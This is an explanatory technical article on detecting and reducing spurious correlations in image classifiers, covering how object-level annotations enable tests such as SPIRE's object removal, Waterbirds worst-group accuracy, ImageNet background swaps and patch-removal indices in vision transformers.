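# Detecting and mitigating spurious correlations in image classifiers with object-level annotations

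## What is a spurious pattern, and what does an object annotation add?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tennis racket". It learns by adjusting its weights to fit photographs that people have labelled, and it may come to rely on any feature that helps it predict those labels. A spurious pattern is a feature that a classifier uses because it occurs with the label in the training data, even though it does not make the label true and may not predict it elsewhere. Object-level annotations record where an object lies in an image. Researchers can use these annotations to test a classifier for spurious patterns and train it to depend less on these patterns.

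For example, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained a classifier on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The classifier detected tennis rackets partly by detecting people. It recognised a racket 86.6% of the time when the picture also contained a person, but only 41.2% of the time when it did not. Its false alarms, where it reported a racket that was not there, all came from pictures with people in them.

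Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that rely on this causal sense. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does social harm. The racket pattern is spurious on the first two grounds, since a person in the picture does not make an object a racket, and rackets also lie on benches and hang in shops. Plumb and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether a pattern is spurious or valid, and they add that a repair may not be worth the trouble for someone who is certain that the mix of images will never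 change.

### Why training rewards the pattern and testing hides it

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on the training photographs. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces. For example, a function can fit the COCO photographs by recognising the strings and frame of a racket or by relying on the player.

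The player is very good evidence that an image contains a racket. Rackets appear in 3% of COCO's images, and people appear in 54% of all images but 99% of those with rackets. By these rounded figures, about one in 18 images with a person also contains a racket, compared with about one in 1,500 images without a person. A classifier that ignored the player would make more mistakes on COCO.

An ordinary test set does not reveal the classifier's reliance on people, because it comes from the same source as the training set and has the same mix of images. If 99% of the test rackets appear with people, the classifier's accuracy on rackets is 0.99 × 86.6 + 0.01 × 41.2, or about 86.1%, so its failures on rackets without people lower the score by only half a point. In a collection where half the rackets had no person near them, the same classifier would find only 63.9%. This difference between the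 mix of images in training and in use is called a distribution shift. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a model trained to minimise average loss can score very well on test data from the same distribution and still fail consistently on rare kinds of example.

The racket classifier was a ResNet18, a small network design from 2016, so its results are dated. More recent systems, at least up to 2025, have the same weakness. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 757 COCO photographs with an unlikely one, which gave 1,387 counterfactual images (edited copies with one object, or the background, removed, added or replaced). Then they asked the models about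 a different object that was still in view. The accuracy of one model, Kimi-VL, fell from 91.0% on the originals to 85.6% on the edited copies, and four others lost between 2.8 and 4.5 points. Damage from the editing may explain part of that loss. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to limit the damage by discarding poor images by hand.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a much worse result, with the best of 15 vision-language models answering only 37.1% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. But those questions are based on GPT-4o mistakes traced to 124 types of spurious correlation. The score therefore shows how models perform on cases chosen for their difficulty and gives little indication of how often such cases occur.

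### Four splits and two gaps

If an overall score hides the pattern, splitting up the test set can reveal it. Plumb and colleagues call the object to be detected Main (here the racket) and the other object Spurious (the person). They sort the images into four splits by which of the two they contain. The last two columns of the table apply the rounded COCO shares to 10,000 imaginary photographs.

| Split | Racket | Person | Accuracy | Images | Errors |
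|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 86.6% | 297 | 40 |
| Just Main | yes | no | 41.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Just Spurious | no | yes | 99.5% | 5,103 | 26 |
| Neither | no | no | 100% | 4,597 | 0 |

The recall gap is the accuracy on Both minus the accuracy on Just Main, which is 45.4 points for the racket classifier. It measures how much less often the classifier detects a racket when no person is present. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on Neither minus the accuracy on Just Spurious, which is 0.5 points here. It measures how much more often the classifier reports a racket that isn't there when a person is present.

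Plumb and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the classifier's errors came from Just Spurious, even though it was 99.5% accurate there. More than half of the photographs fall into that split, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

Just Main has the opposite problem, because it contains very few images. When a split was too small for a reliable estimate, Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images until it had at least 30. An accuracy of 41.2% measured on 30 pictures has a standard error of about nine points, which is large but still far too small to explain a gap of 45 points.

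Rare objects also need a summary score other than accuracy, because a program that never reported a racket would be right on 97% of COCO images. The usual choice is average precision. Precision is the share of reported rackets that are real, and recall is the share of real rackets that the classifier reports. The classifier gives each image a confidence score and reports a racket when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, so it covers all thresholds.

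None of these scores explains an individual prediction. For that, researchers have long used attribution maps, which give each pixel or region a score meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. Such maps can mislead. Plumb and colleagues show a map for a photograph of a tennis player that might well lead a viewer to conclude that the classifier was not using the person to detect the racket. Yet when they removed the person, the classifier missed the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still reported one.

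### From image labels to pixel masks

Removing a person from a photograph requires knowing where the person is, and annotations differ in how precisely they record that location.

The kind of annotation that takes the least work is an image-level label, which records only whether a picture contains a person. This is enough to sort images into the four splits and compute both gaps. It can show that a classifier does worse without people, but pictures without people also differ in other ways. For example, a racket on its own may be lying in a dark cupboard. An image-level label isn't enough to change the person while leaving everything else in the picture alone.

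A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around an object, locates it roughly. One can cover the box with grey and see whether the prediction changes, but this also covers anything else inside the rectangle. For a figure with outstretched limbs, most of the pixels in a tight box may not belong to the figure. A tennis player's box will often include the racket, which Plumb and colleagues had to keep out of the region they covered.

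Patch labels divide the image into a grid and mark the cells that contain the object. They are coarse but follow the object's shape better than a box does, and they are quick to make. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), one annotator labelled 287 bird photographs on a 16-by-16 grid in a little over four hours, or under a minute per picture.

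A pixel mask records exactly which pixels belong to the object. With a mask, one can cut the object out, fill the hole with plausible background, or paste the object into another photograph. Most methods that use edited images to test or repair classifiers start from masks, or from a model that predicts them.

The main source of masks is COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted images of objects in ordinary, cluttered scenes rather than posed in the centre of the frame, so they searched Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with scenes. The average image contains 3.5 categories of object, and only one image in ten contains a single category. COCO is therefore well suited to studying objects that occur together, but its co-occurrence rates partly reflect how its makers searched and may not match those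 of other collections.

Crowd workers annotated the images in three stages. Eight workers marked the categories present in each image, eight more put a cross on every instance, and then one worker traced each object's outline and three to five others checked it. Tracing took about 80 seconds per object. The full collection has 2.5 million annotated objects in 328,000 images, and the 2014 release provides masks for 80 categories.

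The masks have three limits for this use. Lin and colleagues outlined "things" such as people and chairs but left out "stuff" without clear boundaries, such as grass, sky and street, so COCO's original masks separate a racket from a player but don't cover the court. When an image had many instances of one category, workers outlined 10 to 15 and marked the rest as one crowd, so spectators at a match may share one mask. Some outlines are also coarse. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes a refined set, made with the segmentation model SAM and checked by hand.

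### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The correlations in COCO are those that happen to occur in its photographs. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study a correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of a photograph collection that has a pixel mask for every bird and pasted them onto photographs of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

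A group is one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. These groups are the same as the four splits. If the waterbird is Main and the water is Spurious, the 56 waterbirds on land are Just Main. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

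Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported that an ordinarily trained ResNet50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Roder and Schweighofer repeated ordinary training in 2026 and obtained 93.6% and 74.9%. The two averages are not comparable, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, while Roder and Schweighofer count every test image equally. The worst-group figures involve no such weighting, and the gap between them suggests that the training recipe alone can change this score considerably. When Roder and Schweighofer dropped the 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

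Large general-purpose models are also affected, even though they never train on the Waterbirds task. Roder and Schweighofer found that Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group, although their prompt told it to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, scored 60.0% and 31.5%. Some errors on Waterbirds may not be due to the background, however, because the dataset has some wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

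### Objects and backgrounds

The racket classifier relies on a co-occurring object, while a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, and the two require different annotations. To remove a co-occurring object, one must know what it is and where it is in the image. To remove a background, one needs only a mask of the object to be detected, not a list of what the background contains. Roder and Schweighofer define the foreground of an image *x* as *x* ⊙ *m* and the background as *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*), where the mask *m* is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. By this definition, the tennis player is also part of the racket's background. A test on the whole background is less specific, since it can show that a classifier uses something outside the mask but not what it uses.

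Both forms occur in COCO. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that objects in COCO often appear in characteristic settings, and argues that vision-language models may still rely on the setting when the object is missing or hard to make out.

Counting which objects appear together is a poor guide to finding such patterns without testing the classifier. Plumb and colleagues hid objects in images and checked how the predictions changed. They found that their COCO classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people are no more common in pictures of toothbrushes than in COCO as a whole. In a separate experiment, they varied how strongly pairs of objects were correlated in training, and for 5 of 13 pairs the classifier lost little or no accuracy even as the correlation became nearly perfect. A pattern can also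 be negative. Cats appear in 4% of all COCO images but in only 1% of those with a tie, and the classifier treated a cat as evidence that there was no tie.

Some patterns, such as a colour cast over the whole picture, have no location, so no mask, box or patch label can pick them out.

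## How can one test whether a classifier relies on a particular object?

One can test whether a classifier uses people to detect tennis rackets by removing the people from a photograph that contains both and running the classifier again. A classifier that relied only on the racket would give the same answer. Plumb and colleagues built this test into SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), which looks for this kind of reliance and then retrains the classifier to reduce it.

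### Removing the object and counting changed predictions

SPIRE starts from the images in Both, which contain Main and Spurious. It removes Spurious from a copy of each image and runs the classifier on the original and the copy. The score for the pair is the share of these images for which the prediction for Main changes. When Main was a racket and Spurious was a person, this share was 63%. The test needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

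Plumb and colleagues removed an object either by covering its bounding box with grey or by deleting the pixels inside its mask and using a separate network to fill the hole with plausible background (inpainting).

A removal test can show that a model relies on an object, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether that reliance is spurious. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran such a test on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. Removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases. They considered this reasonable, since a pot without a plant looks more like a trash can. Removing a car affected the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. They judged this less frequent dependence undesirable and potentially catastrophic in a self-driving car.

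### Why edit a photograph instead of comparing different ones?

Photographs of rackets with and without people also differ in other ways, so comparing them is simpler than editing photographs but less conclusive. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, noticed that COCO's pictures of skateboards with people all show similar viewpoints, while the few skateboards without people appear from more varied angles. If a classifier misses a skateboard that has no rider, the cause could be the missing rider or the unfamiliar angle. In an edited pair, the skateboard, the angle and the lighting stay the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the edit. However, the edit may do more than remove the person, since a grey box also hides some background and looks odd.

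Natural comparisons also run short of photographs. Singh and colleagues scored each pair of categories by a ratio:

bias(*b*, *z*) = average predicted probability of *b* in images with *b* and *z* ÷ average predicted probability of *b* in images with *b* but not *z*

They calculated the ratio on a fifth of the training images, which they had held out of training. For tennis rackets and people it was 4.15, meaning that the classifier gave rackets about four times as high a probability when a person was present. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got 1.26. For baseball gloves and people, they got 31.32, compared with the original 339.15.

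Kim and colleagues say such differences arise because the score depends on the particular trained model. The small number of images may also contribute. Only 24 training images show a racket without a person and only 19 show a baseball glove without one, so a fifth of the set would contain about five and four of them, respectively. A ratio is very unstable when its denominator is an average over so few images, especially when that average is close to zero. Still, 18 of the 20 most affected categories appeared on both lists. The tennis racket was one of the two that dropped out.

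SPIRE creates images of rackets without people by editing the more than 2,000 photographs that show both, so it doesn't require natural photographs of rackets without people. Natural photographs are still useful as a check because they contain no traces of editing. Plumb and colleagues also compared accuracy across the four natural splits for the patterns that SPIRE found, and they found large recall and hallucination gaps.

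The two measurements need not agree exactly. Removing people changed 63% of the racket predictions, while the recall gap was 45.4 points. The change rate counts changes in either direction on individual images, whereas the gap compares average recall on two different sets of images. Rackets photographed on their own may also be easier to recognise, for example because they fill more of the frame.

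### Searching COCO for patterns

COCO's 80 categories give 6,320 ordered pairs of Main and Spurious. Plumb and colleagues tested the roughly 2,700 pairs that had at least 25 training images in Both. For 29 of these pairs, or about 1%, removing Spurious changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. Over all pairs, the mean rate of change was 10.0% and the median was 7.7%, so covering part of an image usually didn't change the prediction.

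To describe how strongly the objects in a pair go together in the data, Plumb and colleagues define bias as

bias = [P(Spurious | Main) − P(Spurious)] ÷ P(Spurious)

where P(Spurious) is the share of all images that contain Spurious, and P(Spurious | Main) is its share among images with Main. This is a property of the dataset alone, unlike the score of the same name that Singh and colleagues calculate from a classifier's predictions. The table shows nine of the 29 pairs.

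| Main | Spurious | Share of all images with Spurious | Share of images of Main with Spurious | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tie | cat | 4% | 1% | −0.66 |
| toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% | −0.01 |
| bird | sheep | 1% | 1% | 0.00 |
| frisbee | person | 54% | 83% | 0.54 |
| tie | person | 54% | 95% | 0.76 |
| tennis racket | person | 54% | 99% | 0.83 |
| dog | sheep | 1% | 3% | 1.05 |
| frisbee | dog | 4% | 24% | 5.44 |
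| fork | dining table | 10% | 76% | 6.56 |

A bias of zero means the two objects are independent. Adding 1 to the bias gives the factor by which the presence of Spurious multiplies the probability of Main. Compared with COCO as a whole, a fork is about 7.6 times as likely in images with a dining table, and a tie is about a third as likely in images with a cat.

Bias values for different Spurious objects are hard to compare because the maximum, 1 ÷ P(Spurious) − 1, depends on how often the object appears. People appear in 54% of images, so the maximum for them is about 0.85, and the racket's bias of 0.83 is close to that. For dining tables, the maximum is about 9.

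### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

The bias is almost zero for toothbrushes and people, and for birds and sheep, so a classifier can rely on an object that is barely correlated with the class. Correlation also doesn't guarantee reliance, since accuracy fell only a little for 5 of the 13 pairs in the controlled experiment.

Counting objects also cannot show whether a classifier relies on one object to detect another, because a statistic that treats the two objects alike cannot show the direction of reliance. A classifier may use people to detect skis without using skis to detect people, but the bias of the pair, P(Main and Spurious) ÷ [P(Main) × P(Spurious)] − 1, is the same whichever object one calls Main. Singh and colleagues stress that their own score captures only one direction at a time.

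It is less clear why a classifier would use an uncorrelated object. People may be informative within some kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, even if they are not informative over the whole dataset. Object size may also matter. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested ten image-recognition networks with the reverse edit, greying out everything except the object. They then used each network's features to look for other objects of the same category. For the smallest third of objects, the networks kept on average 20% of the accuracy they had with the full image, compared with 80% for the largest third. A toothbrush usually takes up few pixels, so a network may need other evidence to recognise it. That would explain why the network uses the toothbrush's surroundings, but not why it uses people in particular.

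### Negative patterns

In a negative pattern, such as the one between cats and ties, removing the cat can make the classifier detect a tie that it had missed. The accuracy gaps usually reverse as well. In pictures without cats, the classifier should recognise ties better but also report more ties that are not there. Plumb and colleagues found that the signs of both gaps generally matched the sign of the bias.

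SPIRE can find negative patterns because it counts every changed prediction, whether the classifier stops detecting Main or starts detecting it. Earlier scores for classifiers counted changes in only one direction.

Shetty and colleagues removed the objects in an image one at a time by inpainting. They reasoned that a keyboard classifier should give a higher score to any copy that still contains the keyboard than to the copy without it. In one of their examples, the classifier scored a picture at 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. They summarised such violations in two ways:

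- V-min is the share of images of a category in which the lowest score for any copy with one context object removed is below the score for the copy with the category itself removed.
- V-mean makes the same comparison with the average score of the copies with a context object removed.

For a classifier built on VGG-19, a 2014 network, V-min averaged 34% and V-mean averaged 24% across COCO's categories. Violations exceeded 90% for the computer mouse, even though the classifier's average precision for that category was 0.88.

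Suppose that a classifier scores a picture of a cat and a tie at 0.3 for "tie". Removing the cat raises the score to 0.6, and removing the tie lowers it to 0.1. The copy that still contains the tie has the higher score, as it should, so neither V-min nor V-mean counts a violation. Both measures miss the cat's effect because its presence lowers the score. They also give only one number per category, so they can show that the mouse classifier depends on context, but not which object is responsible.

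The score that Shetty and colleagues used for segmentation has neither limitation. For each pair of objects, it counts how often removing one raises or lowers the accuracy of the other's outline by more than a set amount. They did not use an equivalent score for classification.

Singh and colleagues exclude negative patterns, in which an object suppresses a detection, at three points. For each category, they consider only objects that appear in at least 20% of its COCO images, which rules out cats for ties because cats appear in only 1% of the images with ties. They then keep only the object with the highest ratio, whereas a negative pattern has a ratio below 1. Finally, they keep the 20 pairs with the highest ratios. These choices suit their goal of helping classifiers recognise objects without the other objects that usually appear with them.

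### How reliable is the count?

With only 25 images, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 60%. For rackets and people, with more than 2,000 images, the standard error is about one point.

When 2,700 pairs are tested at once, some could reach the threshold by chance. However, a pair whose true rate is the median 7.7% has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the threshold of 10 changed predictions out of 25. A pair with a true rate of 30% has a 19% chance. The list of 29 may therefore include some patterns that are weaker than measured, but probably few that are due to chance alone. Measuring the selected pairs again on new photographs would correct the overestimates.

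When researchers measure many noisy effects and report only the largest, they will usually overestimate it. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) started from 32 candidate cues for each object and reported the one with the largest accuracy gap. The researchers therefore compared their results with a random baseline, and concluded that the gaps were statistically significant.

A high score could also result from the grey box itself. Plumb and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain changes of 40% or more, because the typical rate over all pairs is so low. This is reasonable evidence, but people often take up much more of a picture than other objects, and a larger box may change more predictions. Covering an equally large area that does not contain the person would be a stricter control.

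Negative patterns remain hard to find even with a score that can detect them. Ties appear in 3% of COCO's images and cats in 1% of those, so a training set of 100,000 images would contain only about 30 with both, barely above the cutoff of 25. If the negative correlation were stronger, the pair would fall below the cutoff and be excluded from the search. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting from other groups of images. For example, one could paste cats into images from Just Main, although pasted objects often look out of place.

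Counting changed labels also ignores how much the classifier's confidence changes. If the classifier reports a racket whenever its confidence is above 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change. The count is also harder to use with poor classifiers. If a classifier detects Main in only 30% of the images in Both, removing Spurious can eliminate at most those detections, so a positive pattern could not reach the 40% threshold through lost detections alone.

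Comparing probabilities avoids these cutoffs. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 1. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the size of the change in the probability of "yes". When the researchers removed the ducks from a picture and asked about the statement "Children running near ducks", the distance was 0.996. The model was right to change its answer, so the distance alone does not show whether a dependence is spurious.

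### Removal tests on newer models

The COCO classifiers in these studies are small by current standards, and researchers have since applied removal tests to other kinds of model. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a test of LLaVA-1.6-7B that removes Main instead of Spurious. The model still reported Main in 64.8% of images from which it had been inpainted out, and in 61.2% of images that showed only the background. These rates suggest that the setting can be enough to make the model report Main, but they don't show which part of the setting is responsible. Vision-language models may also tend to answer "yes" in general.

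When such tests remove an object from an image, the edit must be clean, because a leftover shadow or outline could still reveal the object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three removal programs before testing driving models. Annotators viewed the original and edited frames side by side and rated whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone, and whether the rest of the frame was intact.

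Vision transformers make it possible to remove part of an image without filling the gap. These networks divide an image into patches and process each patch as a separate token. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops the tokens for a region from the input, so no grey box or painted background can affect the network's output.

*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) provides 97,722 COCO images for tests that replace an object instead of removing it. One randomly chosen object in each image was replaced, and an object detector was used to check that the new object was recognisable.

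The broadest recent evidence still comes from comparing different photographs. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini recognised COCO objects 88.0% of the time when the chosen cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared images of objects with typical and unusual companions. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with the unusual companions across five model families, and the gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. Differences in viewpoint or object size could explain part of the drops in both studies, as they could for Singh and colleagues' results on skateboards.

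Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes, some of which combine objects that never appear together in COCO's training images. SPIRE cannot test such pairs by removing an object, because their Both split is empty. The generated scenes make it possible to test them, but each scene is a new picture rather than an edited copy, so the comparison is less closely controlled than one between matched pairs.

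## How can reliance be found when the spurious feature is not known in advance?

SPIRE tests one named object at a time, so it can find reliance only on objects that someone has annotated. A classifier may also rely on something nobody annotated, such as a tennis court, a watermark or snow. To look for this, researchers mark the object the label refers to and measure how much the prediction depends on the rest of the image. They can replace the surroundings or remove the object and see whether the prediction changes, or they can score each region's contribution to the prediction and check where the highest scores lie.

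Most of these tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. All of its roughly 50,000 validation images have bounding boxes around the labelled object.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds using either bounding boxes or GrabCut, a program that estimates an object's outline.

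In one experiment, networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered with more background, classified 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a good deal of information about the label, but this doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses that information.

To measure how much a classifier relies on the background, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto two new backgrounds, one from another image of the same class and one from an image of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random-class backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so editing artifacts should lower both accuracies by about the same amount and largely cancel out in the gap.

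A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Accuracy fell 19.9 points from the original images to those with random backgrounds, but the same-class control shows that only 6.0 of those points come from changing the class of the background. The model lost the other 13.9 points even when the background still matched, so edit artifacts probably explain much of that loss.

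The same architecture had a gap of 14.3 points when Xiao and colleagues trained it only on images from the nine classes. They checked whether fewer images or broader classes explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network report the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, not a typical error rate. They also estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images, because the networks classified these images correctly in the original but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. The estimate does not subtract errors caused by the pasting itself, so the true share is probably lower.

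### Salient ImageNet and Hard ImageNet

An average over nine broad classes can hide a few classes with much stronger reliance on spurious features. Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet helps to find them, starting from a trained network instead of object annotations. As Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) explain in *Hard ImageNet*, the procedure takes the five units in the network's second-to-last layer that contribute most to each class's score. Annotators then judge whether each unit responds to something essential to the class or something spurious. A map of where an essential unit is active serves as a rough mask of the object.

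Most units responded to essential features. But in 15 classes, including volleyball, snorkel, hockey puck, ski and the space bar of a keyboard, all five units responded to spurious features, so the procedure could not produce a mask. Moayeri and colleagues paid crowd workers to draw pixel masks for these classes. The resulting dataset, Hard ImageNet, has 19,097 training and 750 validation images. They ran three tests on it and, for comparison, on RIVAL10, which has masks for 20 ImageNet classes that are more typical.

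The first test removed the object. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet still chose the missing object's class, out of 1,000, more than half the time, which was several times the rate for RIVAL10's classes. Moayeri and colleagues also gave two networks a new final layer for the 15 classes, so that random guessing would score 6.7%:

| Image | DeiT-Small (transformer) | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
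| Original | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object's pixels greyed out | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Object's whole box greyed out | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box covered with neighbouring background | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Removing the whole bounding box lowered accuracy more than greying out only the object's pixels, possibly because greying out the pixels leaves a silhouette. Even with the box removed, both networks were right far more often than chance.

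The second test added equal amounts of random noise to the object and to the rest of the image. On Hard ImageNet, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object, the opposite of what one would expect for typical objects.

The third test measured how well the region highlighted by Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, overlapped with the object's mask. The overlap was about 21% for the transformer and 18% for the ResNet50, lower than on RIVAL10. This is the weakest evidence of the three, since a coarse map will overlap poorly with a small object even when centred on it.

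The objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10. ImageNet networks usually receive a central crop of each test photograph, and Moayeri and colleagues found that this crop sometimes cuts out the object. A network can classify such an image correctly only by using the object's surroundings.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Dropping patches from a vision transformer can also give each image a score of its own. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which Kang, Anzaku and colleagues published in its final form in April 2026, uses a transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. The method has three steps:

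1. Run the network on the full image and record its confidence in the correct class.
2. Drop one patch from the input, run the network again and record how far the confidence falls. This fall is the patch's influence. Repeat for all 196 patches.
3. Compare the patches outside the object's bounding box with those inside it.

Kang and colleagues make the comparison in two ways:

maximum index = highest influence outside the box ÷ highest influence inside the box

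average index = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside the box

A value above 1 means the patches outside the box matter more than those inside it. If removing one patch of a player lowers the confidence by 0.12, and removing any one patch of the ball lowers it by at most 0.04, the maximum index is 3.

Kang and colleagues applied this to three networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labelled images in the usual way. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabelled images. DINO learned by matching the outputs of a second copy of the network, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. They excluded 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. The table shows the average maximum index.

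| Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| – object in 1–40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| – object in 121–160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one network wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| – object in 1–40 patches | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| – object in 121–160 patches | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

On images that all three networks classified correctly, DINO's index was about half that of the others. Training can therefore change how much a network uses the surroundings, even when the architecture stays the same. On the harder images, the three networks' indices were much closer.

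Kang and colleagues also conclude that networks rely more on surroundings when they make mistakes. Their figures support this mainly for small objects. For the largest objects, the supervised and MAE networks had a lower index on the harder images than on the easy ones.

The index itself also depends on object size. If an object covers 20 patches, the index compares the maximum influence of those 20 with the maximum of the 176 patches outside it. Even if influence were unrelated to location, the most influential patch would lie outside the box about 90% of the time. The average index does not have this problem, and for the supervised network it showed the opposite trend on correctly classified images, rising from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest.

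The same three classes had the highest maximum index in all three networks on correctly classified images: space bar, puck and ping-pong ball, with averages between 2.6 and 5.0. To find out why, Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images from across ImageNet. Some showed clear spurious patterns, such as reliance on the people in sports photographs or on a watermark. In others the cause lay in the annotations or the labels:

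- Boxes were inconsistent. In one picture of rapeseed the box contained a few plants, and in another it contained the whole field.
- Some objects, such as ping-pong balls, filled only a single patch.
- Some classes were nearly identical. ImageNet has separate classes for "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard", although the photographs can look almost the same.

A high index is therefore a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that there is a spurious pattern. The index can also be low when there is one, because the method removes only one patch at a time. If a player covers 60 patches, the other 59 may be enough to keep the classifier's confidence high.

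Nobody has checked the index against a large set of known spurious patterns. Kang and colleagues compared it, on 4,375 images, with a test that adds noise inside and outside the object. The two tests agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object for 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the network and the index. The low end of that range is weak agreement for a yes-or-no question.

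### Which parts of the background still suggest the object?

Another way to locate evidence uses the last step of many image classifiers. Such a network first turns the image into a small grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of features for each cell. It then averages the features over all cells, which is known as global average pooling, and a final linear layer converts the average into a score for each class. Because that layer is linear, the order of the two operations does not matter:

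score of the image for a class = average over all cells of the cell's score for that class

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this identity to find which class each cell supports, without retraining the network. It then fills the object's bounding boxes with a solid colour and counts the images in which at least one background cell still has the correct class as its top prediction.

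| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The first column would be misleading on its own. Swin and MaxViT use attention, which passes information between distant parts of an image, so a cell over the background may contain evidence from the object. When Karjauv covered the object, most of the activations over the background disappeared. An attribution map made from the last layer of such a network can therefore highlight the background even when the evidence came from the object.

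For a few classes, covering the object hardly changed the activations. MaxViT still had at least one background cell that predicted the correct class in 98% of basketball images and 98% of images of bearskins, the tall fur hats of ceremonial guards. Swin reached 96% for both. Karjauv looked at the images and found that the basketball cells often lay over players and the court, while military uniforms seemed to trigger "bearskin". Because one cell is enough for an image to count, these figures do not measure how often the networks would label the whole image correctly without the object.

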